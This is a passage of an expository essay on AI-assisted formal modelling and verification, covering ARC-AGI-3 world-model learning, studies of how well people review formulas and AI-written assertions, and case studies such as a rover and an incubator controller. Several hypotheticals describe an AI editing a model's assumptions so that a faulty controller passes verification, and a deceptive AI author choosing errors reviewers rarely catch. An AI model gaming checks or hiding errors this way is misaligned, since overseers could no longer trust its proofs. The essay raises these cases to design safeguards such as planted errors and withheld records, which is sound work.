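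An AI can learn by acting when it has neither code nor a description. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid, tries actions and has to discover the rules and the goal, which may change from level to level.

OPINE-World (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) plays these games by writing a model of each one as a Python program. It extends the method of WorldCoder, which needed somebody to supply a list of the objects in the environment. OPINE-World also has to identify the objects from the picture.

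After each action, the system stores its observations from before and after the action, and compares the later one with the program's prediction. If they differ, the observation is a counterexample, and the language model rewrites the program. The system then replays the stored history to check that the new program reproduces every transition, including the one the old program got wrong. Once a program passes this check, a planner searches it for a series of actions that should complete the level, and the system tries them in the game.

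In one game, clicking a square changes its colour. A program with that rule predicts the early levels perfectly. In later levels, a click can also change neighbouring squares, so the program's predictions fail and the language model has to find a rule that explains both kinds of level. A failed plan is useful because it reveals an error in a part of the program that matters for the goal.

Plans alone would leave much of the game unexplored, so OPINE-World also keeps a tally of what each action does to each type of object. It gives every combination a priority of

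1 − *c*/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of trials and *c* is how often the commonest result occurred. After one trial, the priority is 0.5. After eight trials with the same result, it falls to about 0.11. If the eight trials split evenly between two results, it is 0.56. These games have no randomness, so a split means that the program is missing some distinction, such as the colour of the square next door.

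With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% on a measure that compares the number of actions it took with the number people need. Claude Opus 4.8 by itself scored 1.5%. Without the tally, the system completed only 12 games and scored 58.2%. In several of the games it failed to complete, it repeated familiar actions and never tried the one that would have revealed a necessary rule. Courtis and colleagues note that by late July 2026, a different system, which Nvidia built on the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, had a reported score of 85.1%.

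Building a model from so little evidence is impressive. But the resulting program makes only one prediction for each action, including untried actions, and Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the history doesn't guarantee correct predictions about objects the player hasn't visited. A player can test a guess by acting on it, but a verifier would need a model that allowed every result still compatible with the evidence. For an untested valve, those results would include both "opens" and "sticks". The tally could at least show where the model should allow more than one result.

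The games are also discrete, and no action has a random result. Continuous motion can be much harder to model, as a benchmark that Hu and colleagues used suggests. In it, an AI writes programs that predict what happens in simulated control tasks, including some with moving bodies. With GPT-4.1-mini, WorldCoder's predictions were 90% accurate where the controller chose from a few distinct actions, such as left or right, but 33% accurate where an action could be any value in a range, such as the force of a motor. Another method, GIF-MCTS, scored 91% and 27%. Newer AI models may well narrow the gap, but even these tasks come from a simulator whose equations are already known.

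### A wrong model that passes every check

PAT-Agent's model of a search for the smallest number in a list shows how a wrong model can pass model checking. The model set a stored value to 3 at the start, never changed it, and allowed the search to stop only when that value equalled the smallest number in the list. The search worked if the smallest number was 3, but if it was 7, for example, the search never stopped and so never gave a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report that model checking found nothing wrong.

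The water tank example can fail in a similar way, with worse consequences. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the controller has a fault that keeps the pump off. An AI writes a correct model, and the verifier rejects the controller because customers can drain the tank below its 10-litre minimum. The AI has permission to repair whatever makes a proof fail, and it adds a condition to the customers' action that lets them draw *d* litres only if *v* − *d* ≥ 10.

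The condition looks reasonable, because nobody can draw water that isn't there. But it says that customers turn off their taps to keep the tank above its safety limit. The revised model now passes all four kinds of check:

- It parses.
- It runs, and it never gets stuck, because customers can always draw nothing.
- It conforms to the records. For twenty years, human operators kept the tank at about 50 litres, so every recorded minute matches a step that the model allows.
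- It satisfies the invariant. The volume never drops below 10 litres, and a theorem prover can confirm this for every possible run.

The verifier therefore approves a controller that never pumps. Customers can still draw 3 litres from the real tank when it holds 11, which leaves 8.

More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, because the operators never let the tank run low. Someone could test for the error by draining the tank to 11 litres and opening the taps, but the safety rule exists to prevent that.

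Two precautions take less work. Engineers could let the AI edit the controller freely but require approval for any new assumption about what customers, weather or machinery may do. They could also give the verifier a few obviously bad controllers, such as one that never pumps and one that never stops pumping. If the verifier approves any of them, the model is wrong. Software engineers use the same idea in mutation testing, planting faults in a program to check whether their tests detect them.

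A planted fault tests the model only against dangers that somebody has thought of. If the model leaves out the rooftop tank from which water can run back, both bad controllers will still fail the check, but a controller that fills the tank to 100 litres every night will pass. To find the omission, someone has to know about the pipe or think to ask whether water can run back.

### Cheap ground truth

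All these tests depend on the right answer being easy to get. In a game, players learn what an action does as soon as they try it, and a mistake loses them only a few moves. Software is almost as convenient, because researchers can copy a program, record any variable, crash a computer on purpose and run everything again. Adding Etcd to SysMoBench took one person four days, most of which went into recording the program's behaviour. If the logs miss a piece of code, researchers can quickly run that code and record it.

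A model of a chemical plant is hard to test because the plant has sensors only where its builders put them, and its most important failures may not have happened yet. Nobody will let a reactor overheat to check a model's prediction. Models of patients are even harder to test, because a doctor can't give the same patient two different doses at the same moment and compare the results, and the next patient may respond differently to both.

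The average scores also don't measure what a safety case needs. Mistakes in a simulator for planning deliveries might only raise costs a little. But a model that reproduces 99% of a plant's recorded behaviour may leave out the one step in which a valve sticks, which is enough to undermine a safety proof.

It is also unclear how well skill at modelling software carries over to physical systems. For Raft, the language models had seen the textbook and sometimes copied it where the real program differed. Textbooks also describe how standard pumps and dialysis machines work, and an AI could just as easily model the standard machine instead of the one in the building, which a technician may have modified. The software's logs exposed the copying, but a difference in a pump might appear only under a load that nobody has recorded.

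A harder test could use past accidents. Researchers would give an AI a plant's drawings, manuals and operating records from before an accident, ask it for a model, and check whether the model allows the events that followed. They would also check that some controllers that had run the plant safely pass verification against the model, because a model that allowed every event would otherwise succeed. The AI must not have read about the accident in training, so the best cases would be small incidents that a company investigated but never made public.

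## Experiments on whether people can check formal models

Few plants have a suitable past accident to test a model against, so someone who knows the plant usually has to read the model and judge whether it is right. Advocates of formal methods often assume that people can do this, because a formula has an exact meaning that anyone can look up. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable or made a similar claim, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

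### Reading temporal logic

Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In signal temporal logic (STL), these words can have time limits, so a formula can require a tank to hold at least 10 litres throughout the first hour.

Siu and colleagues gave 62 people STL specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The team had to avoid its opponents, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants judged whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications and earned money for every right answer.

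Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did better on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A safety reviewer who did the same could find one safe run and miss a harmful one.

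Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. They tended to score somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong.

A verifier could have answered all these questions, because the rules of the game were known exactly. But people who review a world model need the same skill to decide whether to approve its assumptions, for example about customers or pumps, and no verifier can decide that for them. They have to foresee what an assumption allows and compare that with what they know.

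Familiar words can make a formal model harder to check. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter on Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things. This mistake would be easy to make with the draft tank model in which customers turn off their taps to protect the 10-litre minimum, because its condition sounds like common sense.

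In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler language without time limits. They had students and researchers translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
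| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them, which is a reason to let an AI write them. But someone can translate a formula correctly and still not notice that it is wrong for the system.

The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the pump to run in the next minute whenever the tank holds less than 13 litres. Without "always", the formula covers only the first minute. If the tank starts at 50 litres, even a controller that never pumps satisfies the formula.

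Many students also misread "until". In LTL, "the alarm sounds until the operator responds" is true only if the operator eventually responds. A reader who misses this could approve the formula as an assumption about the operator, and the verification would then depend on a response that nobody has guaranteed.

Participants had no software to test their formulas. Greenman and colleagues warn that such software would still miss some mistakes, because it finds no counterexample when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

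### Judging what an AI has written

The experiment closest to reviewing an AI's draft used Python programs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed short functions to 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and more experienced programmers did no better.

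Participants did worst on an incorrect assertion about a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. The assertion would reject the right answer if a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw it identified it as wrong.

If an AI got 900 of 1,000 assertions right, reviewers with these average success rates would accept about 665 of the correct ones and 51 of the incorrect ones. They would reject 235 correct assertions, and the share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% of the original set to 7% of the accepted ones.

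Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion wrong, they worked through a counterexample. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the counterexample to confirm it. They seldom tested assertions this way when the assertions looked right.

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people find errors in AI-written models of physical systems. An engineer might do better on a model of a familiar plant than a programmer does on an unfamiliar function. But a plant model can have hundreds of interacting assumptions, while each assertion in this experiment concerned one short function.

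The study closest in subject matter is *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), in which ten people assessed specifications that an AI had derived from food-safety regulations. They pointed out possible problems in 64 of their 105 comments. This suggests that they read attentively, but it doesn't show how many problems they missed. In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. These ratings are weak evidence that the specifications are correct, because programmers accept about half of the incorrect assertions they see.

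### Translations, diagrams and examples

Translating formulas back into plain language hasn't clearly helped people check them. Siu and colleagues showed their specifications in three forms: raw formulas, indented English and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither it nor the trees made them significantly more accurate. Kaufman and Murali added explanatory comments to some assertions, and these didn't help overall either. Comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions led to worse judgements than exact comments did, and made people more confident than no comment did.

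A translation removes unfamiliar symbols, but readers still have to work out what several conditions allow together. An example shows them some of what those conditions allow.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so software should ask the user a few well-chosen questions. He cites an experiment from *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), in which 15 people were asked to find the correct program among five. The other four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but most were PhD students.

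Without help, participants answered correctly 40% of the time. With one version of the tool, they first judged whether the proposed outputs in two AI-generated tests were right for the given inputs. The tool chose tests on which the candidate programs disagreed and removed the programs that conflicted with a participant's answers. Accuracy rose to 84%, and participants reported less mental effort. Part of the gain came from having only three or four programs left to compare.

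When participants had to supply the output themselves, their accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than with no help. One test asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the correct output, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved 3 if the AI had proposed it. A wrong verdict on a test makes the tool discard the correct program.

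The same method could work for the tank. Suppose an AI has written two drafts of the model, and in only one of them do customers turn off their taps to keep the tank from falling below its minimum. A program could search for a run that one draft allows and the other forbids, such as one in which the tank drops to 8 litres. An operator wouldn't need to read any logic to say whether that could happen. Showing operators such runs seems much more promising than translating the formula better, although the evidence for it is one small study of short programs.

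Lahiri's principle suits the safety specification better than the world model, because people decide how low the tank may go but can be wrong about how the world behaves. For example, an operator who has never seen the tank below 40 litres might say that it can't fall to 8 litres.

Examples can also expose errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification for another program, which returns the elements that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". But when software altered the correct outputs to test whether the specification would reject them, it always accepted an empty list.

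Examples of a system's behavior can look right even when the formula behind them is wrong. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table, and the robot inferred a temporal formula from the lessons. It set the table correctly in every test, but the median similarity between the inferred and true formulas was 0.83 out of 1.

### Whether people and AI do better together

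In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites some of the primary studies on this question. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations from the AI did not reliably improve a team's results when the person and the AI were about equally accurate. Inkpen and colleagues (2022) found that the benefit depended heavily on the person's expertise. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) says that teams often underperform when checking an answer takes a lot of effort. People either rely too much on a confident AI or spend so long checking it that they lose the time it saved.

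Some teams of people and AI do succeed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a language model built on the advice of a conventional stock-control algorithm, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of the person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues used. Human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people received AI explanations and also learned how their decisions turned out. With explanations but no feedback, teams tended to do worse. This is a correlation across studies, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Model review resembles the experiments without feedback,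 because a reviewer who approves a false assumption about a relief valve may not learn of the mistake for ten years.

However, these experiments compare a team with a person or an AI that could do the task alone, and in co-construction often neither can. The AI can't know about a rooftop tank that no document mentions, and most tank operators can't write a formal model. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* reports that Hemmer and colleagues (2024) attribute the advantage of successful teams to such differences in information and ability. A team should therefore do well when the operator contributes facts about the tank. The discouraging average is more relevant when the operator has to decide whether the AI's formula expresses those facts correctly.

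### When the author and the reviewer share a mistake

If people are poor reviewers, a developer could have a second AI review the formal model, but it may miss errors that come from false beliefs it shares with the AI author. Suppose the author gets 10% of its assumptions wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, whatever their cause, 1% of the assumptions will still be wrong after the review. But if half of the errors come from a false belief that both AIs share, and the reviewer misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of the assumptions will still be wrong. A third AI with the same belief would reduce this only to about 5%.

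No published experiment appears to have measured this overlap for formal models. It could be large, because AI models are trained on many of the same textbooks. The draft model of Etcd copied a published algorithm, for example, and an AI reviewer trained on the same paper might have judged the draft correct.

The human reviewer can share the mistake too. Jain and Khurana report that training an AI to please its users can lead it to adopt their beliefs even against the evidence. If an operator says that demand never exceeds 3 litres, the AI may agree without checking the meter records, and the operator may then take its agreement as confirmation.

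An untrustworthy AI is a harder problem because it can choose which errors to make. Kaufman and Murali's participants caught about half of the incorrect assertions on average, but only one in ten of those about common numbers. An AI trying to hide an error would write the second kind and add a comment that left out the crucial condition. Detection rates for honest mistakes therefore overstate how well reviewers protect against a deceptive author.

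### Independent drafts, planted errors and unseen data

One remedy is to have several people or AIs, as different from each other as possible, draft the model separately and compare the drafts. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), AI-written specifications passed a strict automated test on 36% of the programming problems, and human-written ones passed on 30.5%. The two groups succeeded on largely different problems, which suggests that a human draft could expose errors that a second AI would repeat. Experts write formal models slowly, so a company might ask them to draft only the most dangerous parts. They should do this before seeing the AI's version.

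If nobody can settle a difference between two drafts, a cautious modeller can allow every step that either draft allows. The combined model is a sound over-approximation if at least one draft is, but it may be so permissive that good controllers fail verification. It will also lack anything that every draft omits, such as the rooftop tank.

A company can also estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in a draft and counting how many they find. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and nine real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the draft probably had about 15 real errors, so about six remain. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of real errors between 11 and 25. To show with 95% confidence that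 reviewers catch at least 99% of errors, the company would have to plant about 300, and the reviewers would have to find them all.

Even a rough figure would be valuable, since nobody has one for models of physical systems. Planted errors would also give reviewers prompt feedback, which their work normally lacks. The main weakness is that real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if the AI is hiding them.

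The third remedy is for the company to withhold some of its records from the author and have a program check whether the finished model allows the events they describe, so nobody has to judge a formula. This catches a model that merely fits the data its author saw, whether through error or by design. A match proves much less than a mismatch, since routine records would not expose the false assumption about customers' taps. The most useful records to withhold are therefore the unusual ones, such as those from the week the pump failed or the day the fire brigade filled up.

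## Case studies of people and AI building models together

Before anyone can test a finished model with planted errors and withheld records, somebody has to find out how the real system works, write it down and correct the first attempts. Several groups described parts of this process in 2025 and 2026, mostly for small systems, but none carried out every step from the first interview to the last update.

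### The workflow, step by step

Suppose a walk-in clinic wants an AI to order its vaccines. The clinic opens every day and uses at most 10 doses a day. The safety rule is that the clinic must never run out.

The work begins with elicitation, getting people to say what they know. An AI agent reads the order records and interviews the pharmacist, who tells it that deliveries take at most two days. She means working days, but doesn't say so because her colleagues have always understood her. The AI may also forget to ask about something, such as what happens if nobody is there to sign for a delivery.

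The AI then drafts the model. The state includes the doses in the fridge and the orders on their way, which can arrive up to two days after the clinic places them. While drafting, an AI can misread its notes or fill a gap by assuming the clinic works as most do, much as Claude modelled a published algorithm instead of Etcd's code.

Next, a computer runs the draft. This exposes crashes and some contradictions, but the wrong delivery time causes neither.

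The pharmacist is most likely to catch the mistake when she sees what the model does. A program searches for extreme runs, and the AI shows them to her as a calendar or a chart. *AI-Assisted Modeling* (2025) describes software that redraws a diagram of the model after every change, whether the user types code, writes a request or speaks. If the pharmacist sees an order placed on the Thursday evening before Easter arrive by Saturday evening, she will object. Good Friday and Easter Monday are public holidays, so the delivery could come as late as Wednesday evening. The clinic might use 60 doses in those six days, and the draft allows for only 20. But she can object only to runs that the program selects, and a run set in June would look fine. She might also reject a possible run because it has never happened.

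The AI then revises the model and reruns the earlier checks, since a correction can break something that used to work. A correction can also be too narrow, such as an exception for Easter that leaves the model wrong at Christmas.

Once the runs look right, a verifier tries to prove that the ordering policy never leaves the clinic without vaccine. If the proof fails, a person has to decide whether the policy, the model or the rule is wrong. An AI with permission to edit all three could make the proof succeed by changing the model to assume faster deliveries.

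After a successful proof, the AI lists the assumptions behind it. A person adds where each one came from and who would know if it changed. For the delivery time, these might be the supplier's contract and the purchasing office. The list will lack anything that nobody thought to state. For example, if the model leaves out power cuts, the list won't include the assumption that the fridge always works.

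A named person then approves the assumptions and the safety rule. This step is weak, because programmers accepted many incorrect assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. Giving the approver the list of assumptions and the runs that caused arguments would at least focus their attention on the parts most likely to be wrong.

Finally, someone must update the model when the clinic changes. Guta and Kusper (2025) warn in *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models* that a formal model can be as hard to maintain as the source code. AI could do much of the editing and rerun the proof. But a change may go unreported. For example, the purchasing office may sign a contract with a slower supplier without knowing that the model exists.

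### A planetary rover

*Can Large Language Models Support Modeling Systems with ASMETA?* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Bergamo, is the most detailed published account of drafting and revising. The researchers had GPT-5.2 model the battery management of a rover that inspects a planet's surface. They used ASMETA, a set of tools for abstract state machines, which consist of data and rules that change the data at each step. They chose twelve of the rover's requirements from a case study prepared for a 2026 conference. For example, the rover must never run out of battery, must head for the nearest charger when it needs one, and must open its solar panels on arrival.

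The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a tutorial on the language, its standard library, the description of the rover and a diagram of its components. A two-sentence request produced seven files, all with problems, which the researchers sorted into nine kinds. Eight were errors of syntax or structure, such as calls to functions that don't exist. The ninth was the use of real numbers, which could have stopped a model checker from working. Given a second, longer prompt that listed the problems, GPT-5.2 fixed three files completely, but two kinds of error remained and a new one appeared. The researchers corrected the rest by hand, partly because another prompt might have introduced new inconsistencies.

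The model now compiled, but running it revealed three more kinds of fault:

- **Duplicated data.** Two components each had their own battery level. GPT-5.2 had misread the arrows in the diagram and declared the same quantity at both ends.
- **Conflicting changes.** In an abstract state machine, the changes from all the rules take effect together at the end of a step. GPT-5.2 had written rules as if each change took effect immediately, as in ordinary code. When the rover had finished one plan and needed to recharge, one rule set it moving and another stopped it in the same step.
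- **Impossibly long lists.** The way GPT-5.2 had defined positions and plans would have required somebody to list every possible value. On the model's grid there are 441 positions and more than 10²⁶ sequences of ten positions.

The researchers again made the corrections themselves. They then generated five random test scenarios of five steps each. Coverage, which measures how much of the model the tests exercise, was satisfactory, but the rover didn't move in any of the scenarios. So they asked GPT-5.2 to write a scenario in which the rover drives to a charger, stops and opens its panels.

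That scenario failed for two reasons. GPT-5.2 had set a value that only the formal model may change, and some of the conditions that the researchers had added to prevent conflicting changes were too strict or wrong. The researchers' corrections were stopping the rover from doing its job, and an AI-written test exposed the problem. This is good evidence for testing people's edits as well as the AI's. The scenario passed once the researchers had fixed both problems.

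Bombarda and colleagues proved no properties of the rover. Their model includes an invariant that the battery level stays above zero, but they checked the model only by compiling, inspecting and running it. In the part of the scenario that they print, the measured battery level is an input, set by hand to 7 near the start and to 2 at the charger. A verifier that let this input take any value would immediately find a run in which it reached zero. To prove the invariant, someone would have to state how much charge each move can use, which depends on slopes, soil and temperature. The case study didn't need these facts about the rover's surroundings, which are the hard part of a world model.

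Switching from real to whole numbers also requires care. One requirement makes the rover report 5% less charge than it measures, as a margin. A reading of 7 becomes 6.65, but rounding to the nearest whole number gives 7 again and removes the margin. A modeller using whole numbers should round down and record the decision.

### From an incubator's requirements to verified code

Collins Aerospace went further towards proof, with a system whose requirements were already in good order. The work is part of PROVERS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to let ordinary product engineers use formal methods. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on the Isolette, an incubator for newborns that a 2009 handbook from the US aviation regulator uses as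 an example.

Engineers describe a system in SysML v2, a language for specifying components and their connections. The Collins team attaches an assume-guarantee contract to each component. One program generates a code skeleton from this description, and a verifier checks the finished code against the contracts.

Given only the requirements, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked for 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens (fragments of text) without completing a single block of contracts. The team attributes this to Codex's limited training on the contract language and its tendency to fall back on an older modelling language.

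They then gave it "meta-rules", reusable instructions for turning a type of English sentence into a contract. To make one, they have the AI extract a candidate rule from a requirement whose correct contract is already known. They try the rule on a sample of requirements and keep it if enough of the resulting contracts are similar to the known one and pass verification within a set budget. Otherwise they reject it or refine it with an expert's help.

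One rule turns "if this condition holds, the output shall be that value" into a case with an assumption and a guarantee. The case is labelled with the page of the original document, so a reviewer can trace the formula to the sentence behind it. Another rule covers outputs that "shall not be changed". For example, if the heater must stay as it is while the temperature is within the desired band, the temperature alone doesn't determine whether the heater should be on, so the contract needs a variable that stores the previous command.

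With these rules, the agent wrote more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements. *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, an abstract by the same team, reports that reaching complete verification of the code took 25 minutes. In one run, the agent repaired about 17 type errors, and people gave only high-level approval.

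The code's logic was defined in advance, so the AI did not derive all of it from the English. This helps because a wrong contract would usually conflict with code that somebody else had written. But the AI could also edit the code, and it might resolve such a conflict by changing the code instead of the contract.

The proofs show that the code meets its contracts, but not that the baby stays warm, because the sample contracts concern the controller's outputs. Whether turning the heater on raises the temperature fast enough depends on the heater, the room and how often a nurse opens the door. Covering this would require a model of the incubator's air, with its own assumptions and validation.

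The claimed gain in speed is also uncertain. The abstract reports that meta-rules increased the number of tasks completed per unit of time about 58-fold, but the slides show an increase from 0.06 to 1.67, or about 28-fold. The baseline completed almost nothing, so the ratio depends on how one counts its failure. The slides also label the demonstration without meta-rules as GPT-5.1 and the one with them as GPT-5.2, so the newer model may account for part of the improvement. The team developed and tested the rules on the same incubator. A fairer test would apply them unchanged to a system the team had never seen. Tahat and colleagues plan to try a use case from another company, DornerWorks, and to support Rust code.

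### Learning a model from a running program

In *Formal Methods Meet AI Guidance for Correct Software Development* (2026), researchers at the University of Limerick give the person a much smaller role. They start from active automata learning, in which a program tries sequences of inputs on a running system and builds a state machine that reproduces its responses. The program needs a list of possible inputs, and compiling this list is a major obstacle to using the technique.

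In the Limerick method, a language model reads a web application's source code and lists everything a user can do, such as pressing a button or submitting a form. A person edits this list, removing irrelevant entries and merging or splitting others. The language model then writes code to perform each action, which the learner then uses. The paper demonstrates the method on one real web application.

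The person never has to judge a formula, and the learner gets its answers from the application rather than from anyone's beliefs about it. Mistakes in the list still affect the model. Suppose a booking site's list has a single entry for submitting a form, whether or not the user has filled it in. The same action will then sometimes succeed and sometimes fail for no visible reason. This will cause problems for a learner that relies on consistent responses, and those problems alert the person to the mistake. An omission is harder to notice. If the list leaves out the browser's "back" button, the learner never tries it, and the model won't include the double booking that pressing the button causes.

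The learned model also reproduces the application's bugs, so somebody still has to write a specification to compare it with.

*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) summarises a talk about a system in which people and a language model develop safety rules for choosing where drones land. Neural networks turn what the drone observes into a symbolic description of the site, the language model writes the rules, and a logic program applies them to each possible landing zone. People check and refine the rules over several rounds. The speaker reported better safety performance than purely neural methods, so explicit rules don't have to reduce performance. However, if the neural networks miss a cable, the description omits it too.

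### CatColab and ARIA's plans

These teams each put together their own workflow. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme wants general tools that people in many fields could use. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to rest on the specifications and assumptions, so people need help with those above all. Her 2026 thesis asks the programme's human–AI interaction teams for five main capabilities, alongside runtime monitoring:

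- Authoring: people and AI develop models and specifications together, in text or diagrams.
- Elicitation: the software helps people express goals and assumptions, including knowledge that is unspoken or spread across several people.
- Auditing: it brings up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people have good reasons for trusting a specification.
- Oversight: people can follow work that moves far faster than they are used to, and can trace who or what made each change.
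- Iteration: teams update their models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more.

The thesis describes success as a small team being able to steer and audit a much larger group of AI agents, but gives no way to measure it.

One existing tool is CatColab, a website from the Topos Institute where several people can build a formal model together. According to its documentation, it is meant to let people take part without specialised technical expertise. Each model uses a language suited to its subject, and the software checks that the model follows that language's rules. Carlson (2025) announced an early release in *CatColab 0.2* and called it experimental. The Topos Institute had reached version 0.6 by June 2026.

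*Changing the frame*, a September 2026 essay in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, the programme's online collection of working documents, explains how an AI might take part in building models. The essay uses "frame" to mean the concepts a model may use and the rules it must follow. A spreadsheet has a very loose frame, so it allows litres per hour to be added to litres per minute. A frame that tracked units would reject the sum, whoever typed it. The essay argues that such tight frames matter more now because reviewing an AI's work is passive and often boring, and people miss mistakes they would have noticed if they were doing the work themselves. But people also need to be able to change the frame when it stops them from stating something true.

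Its demonstration uses a public sample of US airline tickets in three tables: one for tickets, one for each direction of a journey and one for individual flights. A language model drafts a loose frame in which every column is plain text and imports the data. An ordinary program, not the language model, then checks that every flight belongs to a journey that exists. People and the AI then propose tighter rules, such as that every ticket covers at least one journey, and the program tests them on the data. The essay reports that many of the AI's suggestions passed and some failed.

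This division of labour is sensible because the AI can guess freely when a reliable program tests its guesses. But as with the tank, routine records can support a false rule. If none of the clinic's records covers Easter, a two-day limit on deliveries will pass the program's test, and a person has to recognise that it passed only because the records left out the holiday.

The start-up HASH, which leads the programme's interaction work, has built an editor for Petri nets called Petrinaut. In a Petri net, tokens that might represent lorries or batches of medicine move between places as events occur. A September 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook describes a richer version in which tokens carry data that can change over time. For example, a batch could carry its expiry date and leave the warehouse only if it has a year of shelf life left. The post models an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet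 of trucks and a semiconductor factory to show the range of systems the language can represent. Showing that a model matches a particular factory is a separate task. The language also draws the delay before each event from a probability distribution, which is a problem when nobody can justify the choice of distribution.

HASH said in May 2026 that it was running pilot projects with firms in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains and studying how people and AI write, elicit and audit models with another tool, Brunch. Its account includes no measurements from the pilots. Ink & Switch, a research lab building collaboration software for the programme, says in *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* that failure to achieve all of the programme's goals is the likely outcome.

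As of late 2026, authoring is the most advanced of the five capabilities, with working editors and demonstrations. CatColab's checks on data cover a small part of auditing. Elicitation and oversight are still mostly plans.

### Comparing the cases

| System | Who drafted | Who or what checked | Ground truth available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover's battery management | GPT-5.2 | Researchers, with a compiler and a simulator | Written requirements, but no rover | A model that runs; no property proved |
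| Incubator controller | Codex, using meta-rules refined by experts | A verifier; people gave high-level approval | Contracts already known to be correct | More than 40 contracts; code verified against them |
| Web application | A language model listed the actions; a learner built the model | A person edited the list | The running application | A learned state machine |
| Airline tickets in CatColab | A language model | A type checker and a person | The ticket data | A set of rules that the data satisfy |

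In all four cases, the AI started from written requirements, source code or data. None of them tested whether an AI can elicit unwritten knowledge from a person, such as by getting the pharmacist to mention working days.

None of the case studies had a control group either. Bombarda and colleagues conclude that AI can make formal modelling easier to start and speed up the work, but they did not time anyone writing the same model without AI. They also had to improve ASMETA's error messages because the AI's mistakes were hard to trace, and a beginner without their knowledge of the tool might not have got past the first file. The Collins comparison has a baseline, but it comes from the same team.

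The people who ran these studies also chose the system and the AI, and decided when the model was good enough. A team whose model never worked might not have published. Nobody counted the errors that remained at the end, although that number matters most for safety.

The systems were also small. The rover had twelve requirements, which make 66 pairs to check for conflicts. A plant with 1,200 requirements would have more than 700,000 pairs.

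A controlled experiment could answer some of these questions. Researchers could ask engineers to interview an operator who knows one dangerous fact that appears in no document, and then to model the same small plant. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would have AI help. The researchers would record how many hours each engineer took, whether the model included the fact, and whether it allowed a set of past incidents that the engineers had not seen. If 50% of the engineers found the fact without AI and 80% with it, about 40 engineers in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

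## Results from verified systems and ARIA's programme

None of these case studies ended with a verified system in everyday use. Formal verification has produced results outside the laboratory, but mostly for software, and people did the modelling and proving before language models could help. In one well-documented case, professional hackers spent several years looking for flaws the proofs might have missed.

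### Aircraft that hackers tried to take over

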